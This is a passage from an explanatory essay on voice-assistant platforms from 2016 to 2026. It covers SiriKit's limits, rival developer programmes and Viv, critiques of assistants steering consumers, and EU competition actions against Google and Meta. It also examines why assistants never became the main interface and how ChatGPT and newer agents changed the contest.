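Neither explanation accounts for the whole list. WhatsApp and Skype competed with Apple's messaging and calling services, yet Apple let them work with Siri. Ride booking fits Cunningham's suggestion better, because Apple had no app that could book a ride, as Smashing Magazine's *Will SiriKit's Intents Fit Your App?* (2018) pointed out. Federighi's explanation is weakest for music and video, because Siri could already play songs from Apple's own app and, on the Apple TV, search for films across several services.

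Apple later filled some of the gaps. Its *What's New in SiriKit* (2017) introduced a domain for lists and notes, a year after the complaints. Support for music and podcast apps came in 2019, when *Introducing SiriKit Media Intents* explained how audio apps could take requests. The order in which Apple added these features does not prove a motive, but for three years customers of companies such as Spotify could not ask for a song through SiriKit, while Apple Music's customers could ask Siri.

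### How the other programmes compared

The other companies let developers decide what their software would do. The table draws on CIO's *Why AI will rule all UIs* (2017) and Windows Central's *AI's, Bots and Canvases Part IV* (2016).

| Programme | Opened | What outside developers could offer | Where people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Alexa Skills Kit | June 2015 | "Skills" with their own commands | Echo speakers |
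| Microsoft's Bot Framework | March 2016 | Bots on any subject | Skype, Slack, Line and other chat services |
| Facebook's Messenger Platform | April 2016 | Bots on any subject | Messenger |
| Apple's SiriKit | September 2016 | Actions in Apple's chosen domains | iPhones and iPads |
| Actions on Google | December 2016 | Services that people reached through Google Assistant | Google Home speakers |

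Mark Zuckerberg demonstrated Facebook's Messenger platform with a CNN bot that sent a daily news digest and a 1-800-Flowers bot that took orders. The florist's bot talked to the customer itself, whereas under SiriKit, Siri handled the conversation. But Facebook still controlled Messenger and set the terms on which the florist could reach a billion people there.

Microsoft's tools let a developer write a bot once and offer it on several chat services, which Windows Central considered a broader and more efficient approach than Facebook's. But other companies owned most of those services, so the tools could be popular without bringing anybody to Cortana. In March 2017 Microsoft was still developing a kit that would let developers publish the same bots as Cortana skills.

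Amazon's programme grew fastest. Developers had published about 130 skills by the end of 2015, more than 3,000 by September 2016 and more than 10,000 by February 2017, though these totals do not measure how many skills people used. Tsai preferred Amazon's method because skills could add their own vocabulary, and he cared more about what an assistant could do than about how many phrasings it accepted. Apple's approach spared users from learning a new set of phrases for each app, which mattered because many regular users were already unsure what their assistant could do.

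### Viv

Dag Kittlaus and other founders of Siri wanted an assistant that wasn't tied to any one phone or operating system. Their start-up, Viv, planned to put it into products from many manufacturers, with a logo to show customers that they could talk to the product. Kittlaus argued that no single company could connect to every service people wanted, so Viv would be an open marketplace where any business could offer its services.

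Viv's technology was meant to make that practical. Siri had relied on hand-built models, but Viv's software worked out the user's intent and then assembled a program from the available services to meet it. In a demonstration, Kittlaus asked about the weather at a particular place two weeks ahead, after five in the afternoon, and said that Viv had written a 44-step program in 10 milliseconds to find the answer. An inventor's own demonstration is weak evidence that the technology worked reliably, but if it did, a new florist or airline could join without anyone first predicting how customers would combine it with other services.

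In August 2016 Windows Central quoted Kittlaus saying that Viv had turned down acquisition offers because its goal was to be everywhere. Samsung bought the company that October, and CIO linked the technology to Bixby, the assistant for Samsung's own devices. Like the original Siri app, Viv went from an independent assistant to a phone maker's feature.

### Could an assistant work against its user?

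Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two law professors, thought the danger went well beyond missing apps. They set out the argument in Oxford Law Blogs' *The Rise of the Machines* (2016) and developed it in Stucke and Ezrachi's *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy* (2017). They called the assistant a "digital butler", and their argument runs as follows:

1. People come to trust the butler and stop comparing prices, reading reviews or searching for themselves. They become less aware of the alternatives.
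2. The butler's owner learns their habits, their weak moments and their reservation price, which is the most they would pay for something.
3. The owner uses this knowledge to sell them things they would not otherwise have bought, at prices close to that maximum.
4. Sellers outside the owner's advertising business find it harder and more expensive to reach customers.
5. The owner collects still more data, and newcomers fall further behind.

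The third step could work as follows for a hotel room that normally costs $150. Suppose one traveller would pay up to $220 and another up to $160. At the normal price, the hotel receives $300 from the two of them. If the assistant's owner knows both limits, it could help the hotel charge each traveller $10 less than their maximum, or $210 and $150, for a total of $360. The extra $60 all comes from the first traveller, who never learns that the other paid less. Personal prices can also help some people. A third traveller who would pay no more than $120 might get an empty room for $110.

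Stucke and Ezrachi (2017) also argued that people who relied on an assistant for news would let its owner influence their opinions and even elections. Their evidence was the psychologist Robert Epstein's finding that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Epstein studied pages of search results, which people use differently from a single spoken answer, so his finding shows only that an assistant might have a similar effect.

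Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren of the University of Haifa reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), which considered software that would choose and buy things on a person's behalf. The software could compare far more offers than a person could, check contract terms that shoppers don't read, and choose without being influenced by the colour of the packaging.

Such software could also combine many customers into one large buyer, which could bargain for better terms. A seller who saw only the combined order could not find out what each person would pay. In the hotel example, knowing the two limits would not help the owner if the hotel received one request for fifty rooms. Gal and Elkin-Koren also imagined software that would not buy from a cartel until its prices fell.

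Gal and Elkin-Koren accepted much of the pessimistic case. The large platforms controlled the phones and app stores through which any shopping software had to reach people, and their own assistants had the advantage of being the default. But Gal and Elkin-Koren expected technology to weaken that control in the long run, partly because useful data would come from cars and household appliances that no one company could dominate. They also argued that software that hid good offers would become less valuable to its users. They noted an important exception for cases where the company running the software also sells the products it chooses among.

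#### What the assistants of 2016 could do

Both articles described assistants that people trusted to make purchases, and none of the four products came close to that. People used them mainly for small requests such as the weather. Nothing published shows that any of the four helped a seller charge one customer more than another, and the prediction about news barely applied to them.

Assistant makers could already steer customers to particular businesses in small ways. Cortana chose which hotel chain's bot to suggest in Microsoft's demonstration, and M's trainers could choose which florist received an order.

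The part of Stucke and Ezrachi's argument about excluding rivals fits 2016 best. Apple kept outside music apps out of SiriKit, and Microsoft reserved Cortana's search box for Bing and Edge. Each company could do this simply by controlling the entry point, without a detailed profile of its users.

The shopping software Gal and Elkin-Koren described did not exist on phones either, since none of the assistants negotiated with sellers or pooled orders. M's trainers came closest when they argued with a cable company for a customer, but they were people, not software. The exception to the hopeful case also applied, because the companies that ran the assistants sold music, advertising, software or phones. An independent assistant, as Viv was until Samsung bought it, would have met Gal and Elkin-Koren's conditions better.

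### What European regulators did

The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, examined voice assistants in an inquiry into connected consumer devices and published its final report in January 2022. Companies reported exclusivity deals and restrictions that prevented a device from running two assistants at once. They also complained that the assistant's owner stood between them and their customers and collected the data. Such an inquiry can identify problems, but it does not order companies to fix them.

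The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted later that year, lists virtual assistants among the services that can act as gateways between businesses and customers. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles spoken, written or other requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. If the Commission designates one, its owner must let people change the defaults that steer them to its own products and give outside companies free access to the features the owner's own services use.

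The Commission designated no virtual assistants among the first services it named in September 2023. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Search, Maps and Android among Google's designated services, but not Google Assistant or Gemini. The Commission therefore had to reach Gemini through the rules for Android.

#### Rival assistants on Android

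SiriKit determined which businesses Siri could use. The Android case is about whether rival assistants can use the phone itself. This also affects which businesses they can reach, because an assistant that cannot operate other apps cannot place an order through them. Microsoft had run into this problem with Cortana's Android app.

The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features that Google must open, in four groups:

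| What an assistant needs | Features Google must open |
|---|---|
| A way for people to start it | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word |
| Information about the situation | App data stored on the phone; suggestions based on context; live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
| The ability to act | Actions that apps make available; operating apps through the screen; the phone's settings |
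| Computing resources | Google's AI models on the phone; the assistant's own models; running in the background |

These features go well beyond what SiriKit offered in 2016. With access to the screen, an assistant can open a food delivery app in the background, find the user's usual dish and fill in the address, even if the delivery company has never built a connection for assistants. On Android, Google had reserved this ability for its own services. Both pairs of law professors had predicted this kind of delegated shopping.

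Google must provide access free of charge, on its own phones and on other manufacturers' Android phones, and may not require an assistant to be the phone's default. Most of the measures are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

An assistant that can operate any app could also do serious damage, such as by sending money or reading private messages. The Commission therefore lets Google limit five of the most sensitive features, including operating apps through the screen, to companies that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent assessors will certify them, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Google must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027.

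Certification also leaves Google with some influence over which competitors get in. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Keeping the Gate* compared the decision with the April draft and concluded that the Commission had let Google keep some of the control the draft would have taken away. How much this matters will depend on the standards, because a demanding but fair test may look similar on paper to one that only Google can easily pass.

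Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, had argued before the decision that rivals needed access equal to Google's, and that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The proceedings carried no fine because their purpose was to specify what Google had to do. A week later, in a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced penalties of €460 million for favouring its own services in Google Search and €430 million for restrictions in its app store.

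Google has challenged the Android decision and a companion order on sharing search data, which AI chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive. It filed both cases at the EU's General Court, arguing that the orders would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also says that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Users can install another assistant and assign the home button to it, but the wake word and the ability to operate other apps through the screen are not open to other services. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, and General Court cases often take years, so the 2027 deadline may arrive before a judgment.

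### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Facebook, now called Meta, invited outside bots into Messenger in 2016. In 2025 the European Commission began to examine new terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Regulators were concerned that the terms kept other companies' AI assistants off the service, leaving Meta's own chatbot as the only one available. The terms still allowed a shop to use software to answer its customers, so the dispute was about general assistants that competed with Meta's.

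Meta offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered it to restore free access while the investigation continued. Meta had five working days to comply with the order, the first of its kind since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Competition chief Teresa Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

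Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The Commission published its full reasoning in October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the order restores the earlier conditions, including free service messages, which weakens Meta's complaint about a new subsidy. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out.

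People can download a rival chatbot as a separate app, so its maker can reach them without WhatsApp. But a chatbot inside WhatsApp has the same advantage that M had inside Messenger, and that advantage supports the Commission on this point. The interim order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline.

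## Why did none of them become the main way people used their devices?

Apple, Google and Microsoft each controlled a button, a phrase or a search box that opened its assistant, yet none made its assistant the default interface. Facebook gave up on M in January 2018, while the other three kept trying for years. Their later decisions and the success of ChatGPT make it easier to tell the possible reasons apart.

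### What became of each assistant

Google phased out Google Now. Google Assistant took over its spoken requests, and in 2017 Google turned Google Now's cards into a personalised news feed in its search app. It renamed the feed Discover a year later. Gemini has since replaced the Assistant. It runs on a large language model, software that learns from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost any request.

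Google meant to finish that switch on phones by the end of 2025, but on 20 December it moved the date into 2026 (PPC Land, 2025). It then emailed users that it would start removing the Assistant on 4 September 2026 and that they would not be able to switch back (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). By the end of September, Simons could no longer find the option to switch back on any of three phones (Simons, 2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). Devices that cannot run Gemini keep the Assistant for now.

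In 2018 Microsoft connected Cortana to Alexa so that people could use either assistant to call up the other. This did not increase Cortana's use, according to Kniskern's *Microsoft to kill Cortana app for Windows 10 and 11*. In 2019 Nadella said that Cortana would never compete with Google Assistant or Alexa, and he recast it as a service working behind other products (Thurrott's *Microsoft Kills Cortana in Windows*). Microsoft withdrew the iPhone and Android apps in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023. Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana* dates the Windows closure to the spring, but an earlier version that Neowin quoted gave August, which is more likely because the first reports of the plan described the closure as still to come. Microsoft removed the last Cortana features, two voice tools in Outlook's phone app, in June 2024.

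Siri stayed on every iPhone, but Apple had trouble modernising it. In 2024 Apple advertised a more personal Siri with the iPhone 16, then postponed it in March 2025. The false advertising case that followed cost Apple $250 million (Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). Apple announced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, in June 2026, and released that year's software updates on 14 September.

Alexa grew fastest. Amazon had reportedly sold 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019, and the number of jobs on Alexa and the Echo rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 between 2016 and 2017. In January 2023 Amazon began cutting 18,000 jobs, and the teams behind Alexa and Amazon's other hardware were among the main targets (Bove, 2023, *'They were all dumb as a rock'*).

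### Weak understanding of language

Nadella blamed the technology. "They were all dumb as a rock," he told the Financial Times in February 2023, naming Cortana, Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. He said Microsoft had meant its product to be a new front end to information, but it didn't work. He had a reason to criticize the old assistants, because Microsoft was promoting a new chatbot in Bing that month. But he was also condemning a product he had championed, and Microsoft's own tests from 2016, in which Cortana's software fully interpreted fewer than four requests in five, support his criticism.

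Facebook's researchers wrote in 2017 that chatbots could sometimes complete a single task but "have trouble understanding more than a single sentence" or linking small tasks into a larger one (The Register's *Facebook parlays bot bet into ParlAI dialog framework*). Their examples of conversations that were still too complex included booking a restaurant. Jaime Carbonell, who directed Carnegie Mellon University's language technologies institute, had told Scientific American in 2016 that chatbots were a way to develop intelligent systems but were not yet intelligent systems themselves (Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*).

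Weak understanding cannot be the whole explanation, because Alexa had much the same weakness and people used it more regularly. James McQuivey, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO in March 2017 that a third of Echo owners used Alexa several times a day and another third once a day, whereas many Apple users had tried Siri but did not use it often. Echo owners had paid for a device made for talking to Alexa, so they were bound to be keener than people who got Siri with a phone. The Echo also had no touchscreen, whereas an iPhone owner who gave up on Siri could do the same thing by hand.

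### Touch was often quicker

David Marcus reached a similar conclusion about bots, saying in September 2016 that they had become overhyped very quickly and that Facebook's first tools "weren't good enough to basically replace traditional app interfaces and experiences" (GeekWire). At Facebook's developer conference in April 2017, he acknowledged that Messenger's bots worked better when people picked from menus than when they typed or spoke commands.

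A bot made of menus is close to being an app inside a chat window. Jason Weston, one of the researchers behind Facebook's diagnosis, saw a drawback in the retreat to menus. He told The Register that menus are limited to the options they include, and that he hoped chatbots would one day handle requests nobody had predicted.

A simple model shows how speed and understanding interact. Suppose that speaking a request takes v seconds, doing the task by hand takes h seconds, and the assistant succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the person has to do the task by hand anyway. Speaking saves time on average if

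v + (1 − p) × h < h, or more simply v < p × h

The times by hand in this table are assumptions.

| Task | Time by hand | Longest worthwhile spoken request if the assistant succeeds 30% of the time | The same at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" to a message on the screen | 3 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Setting a timer | 12 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Booking a table | 90 seconds | 27 seconds | 81 seconds |

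Understanding requests better makes little difference for the message, because no assistant can save much of three seconds. It matters much more for the booking, which an unreliable assistant must finish within 27 seconds to be worth using. Speech is also clearly better when h is very large, as it is for a cook with wet hands. The model leaves out the harm a mistake can do, such as ringing the wrong person, so it overstates how useful the assistants were for the tasks where people trusted them least.

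People used assistants for timers, reminders and calls in the car, and tapped or typed for most other things.

### People did not know what to ask

Unlike an app, an assistant does not show its functions on the screen. Half of the regular users Luger and Sellen interviewed could not say what their assistant could do. Microsoft suggested that Cortana users who were unsure what to say try asking "What can you do?"

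*Less chat, more info* (Glaser, 2017) listed low public awareness, mismatched expectations and weak AI among the reasons Messenger's bots had stalled. These causes are hard to separate because failed requests also discouraged people from trying more, as Luger and Sellen's interviews suggest. The Ringer (2017) warned that people whose first bots were gimmicks might not bother with the technology later.

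Marcus's menus dealt with both this problem and the language problem, since a list of buttons shows people what is possible and leaves no sentence to interpret. His observation is therefore good evidence that free conversation was failing, but it cannot show which problem mattered more.

### Little revenue to set against the cost

Alexa is the best evidence that a popular assistant could lose money. *The Voice Assistant Battle 2023* (Tsai, 2022) linked to a forecast that Alexa would lose $10 billion in 2022. Amazon does not publish results for Alexa, so this was an outside estimate. Even if Amazon had sold 200 million devices by then, twice the number reported for 2019, the loss would have been $50 per device that year.

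A lack of revenue explains why Amazon cut jobs, and probably why Facebook closed M, but it does not explain why iPhone owners used Siri so little. Apple made its money from iPhones and kept paying for Siri throughout. A lack of revenue can end the development of an assistant that people like, as nearly happened to Alexa, but it does not directly affect whether someone speaks or taps.

### Limits on outside services

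The more open platforms did no better than the restricted ones, although the owners' restrictions did stop people from doing some things, such as asking Siri for a song on Spotify before 2019. The number of developers working on Messenger bots rose from 10,000 in May 2016 to 34,000 in September, when there were 30,000 bots, according to GeekWire. A year after the bot platform opened, most Messenger bots still could not keep up a basic conversation (Business Insider's *This is Facebook's new plan to get people talking to businesses*). Amazon had more than 10,000 Alexa skills by then, but people still mainly used assistants for a handful of simple commands.

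Opening the assistants to outside developers could not have helped much while the software misunderstood so many requests. Access to other companies' services becomes more important as understanding improves, because an assistant that correctly interprets a request for a restaurant table still needs a way to book it. Apple has now replaced SiriKit's fixed list of request types with a broader system called App Intents, and given developers two to three years to move to it (Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026)).

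### ChatGPT as a test

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022, with no phone button, wake word or place in an operating system. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026)). In early December it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

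ChatGPT's popularity is strong evidence that weak language understanding had held the earlier assistants back. ChatGPT could follow a long conversation and interpret requests in almost any wording, which none of the 2016 products could do. But it also did things they had not attempted, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a contract. Some of its users came for those new abilities, so their adoption is little evidence of whether more people would have used a better Siri for timers and text messages.

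The lack of guidance about what to ask was probably never the main obstacle. ChatGPT is almost a controlled comparison, because its empty text box was no more informative than Siri's microphone, and hundreds of millions of people still worked out what to do with it. Guessing what to ask is much less discouraging when most guesses produce something useful than when most fail.

The case for touch holds up better. People reach ChatGPT by opening an app or a website, often type to it, and read the answer on a screen. They still tap to answer a message or play a song. ChatGPT's user numbers do not show that it has become the default interface. Someone who uses a phone ten times a day and opens ChatGPT once starts there one time in ten, and many weekly users will open it less often.

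ChatGPT also weakens the claim that nobody would pay for an assistant, since about one in twelve of its weekly users has a subscription. Siri and Cortana did too little for anyone to buy them separately. Assistants may still be unprofitable, because each answer from a large model costs money to produce.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

ChatGPT's integration into Siri suggests that being the default was not decisive. Apple built ChatGPT into Siri in December 2024 so that Siri could pass on requests it couldn't handle. OpenAI hoped for more sign-ups and subscribers, and for the prestige of a place on the iPhone (InternetUA, *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri*, 2026). It cut its forecast of extra weekly users as early as January 2025. In court documents that came to light in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the integration had "dramatically underperformed" (Mendes, *OpenAI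 says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*, 2026).

OpenAI had something to gain from admitting this. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their partnership shut out competing chatbots such as its Grok. That claim is weaker if hardly anyone used the partnership. But OpenAI had lowered its forecast seven months before the lawsuit, so it did not invent the disappointment to defend itself in court.

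The integration was also not a true default. Users had to go through several steps to turn it on, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026), and even then Siri received every request first. In Allcott's experiment with search engines, people who did nothing kept the search engine that was already set, and here doing nothing meant not using ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted ChatGPT could open its own app with one tap. The episode shows that being placed inside another company's assistant brings little benefit, but it does not show what ChatGPT would have gained if the iPhone's side button had opened it directly.

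Google's experience suggests that controlling a device helps. ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Google could promote Gemini to everyone with an Android phone. But Gemini's gain of 10.5 points is less than half of ChatGPT's loss of 23.8. The rest went to other chatbots, including Grok, which has no phone platform behind it. Google also improved Gemini's models during that year, so its gain was not due to distribution alone. ChatGPT's audience was still growing as its share fell.

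### The same companies in late 2026

Every company from the 2016 contest has rebuilt its assistant around language models, and OpenAI has joined them.

| Company | Main assistant in 2016 | Main assistant in late 2026 | Controls a major phone or computer operating system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Now, then Google Assistant | Gemini | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cortana | Copilot | Yes |
| Apple | Siri | Siri AI | Yes |
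| Facebook, now Meta | M | Muse | No |
| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT, with agents called Dots | No |

On supported Android phones, "Hey Google" and a long press of the power button, which used to open the Assistant, now open Gemini. Google promises that Gemini will understand the same commands as the Assistant while letting people speak more naturally. Microsoft directs former Cortana users to Copilot, which answers questions using the web. The Microsoft 365 version also draws on a customer's calendar, emails and documents.

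Apple rebuilt Siri with a competitor's technology. In January 2026 it agreed with Google to base the next generation of its own models on Gemini (Google (2026)). The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year (Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026)). Google paid Apple about twenty times as much in 2022, mostly for the search default in Safari, which suggests that the place where people type searches was worth far more than the technology for understanding speech.

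According to Apple (2026), the new Siri can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message or a hotel's confirmation number in an old email. Google Now could already find flight details in Gmail in its early years, but only in the kinds of message its engineers had planned for. The new Siri also has its own app, which opens with Siri but lets users switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

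Apple released its new software without Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which it says would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. Apple says it proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, and asked for 18 months to introduce it, but the European Commission refused. The security risk is real, since attackers have hijacked AI systems to steal data. But Apple's decision to withhold its main new feature for now also shows how much it values exclusive access.

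Like Facebook in 2015, Meta and OpenAI have large audiences but don't control the phones those people use. Both now offer agents, assistants that carry out tasks on their own. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). On 2 December OpenAI opened its agent, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request. The assistants of 2016 could offer information unprompted, but they generally carried out tasks only when asked.

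Only a few thousand people tried M, whereas Muse reached 10 million accounts in weeks, so Meta no longer has to ration its assistant as Facebook rationed M. But an account is only a first try, and nearly every iPhone owner had tried Siri without it becoming the main way they used their phone.
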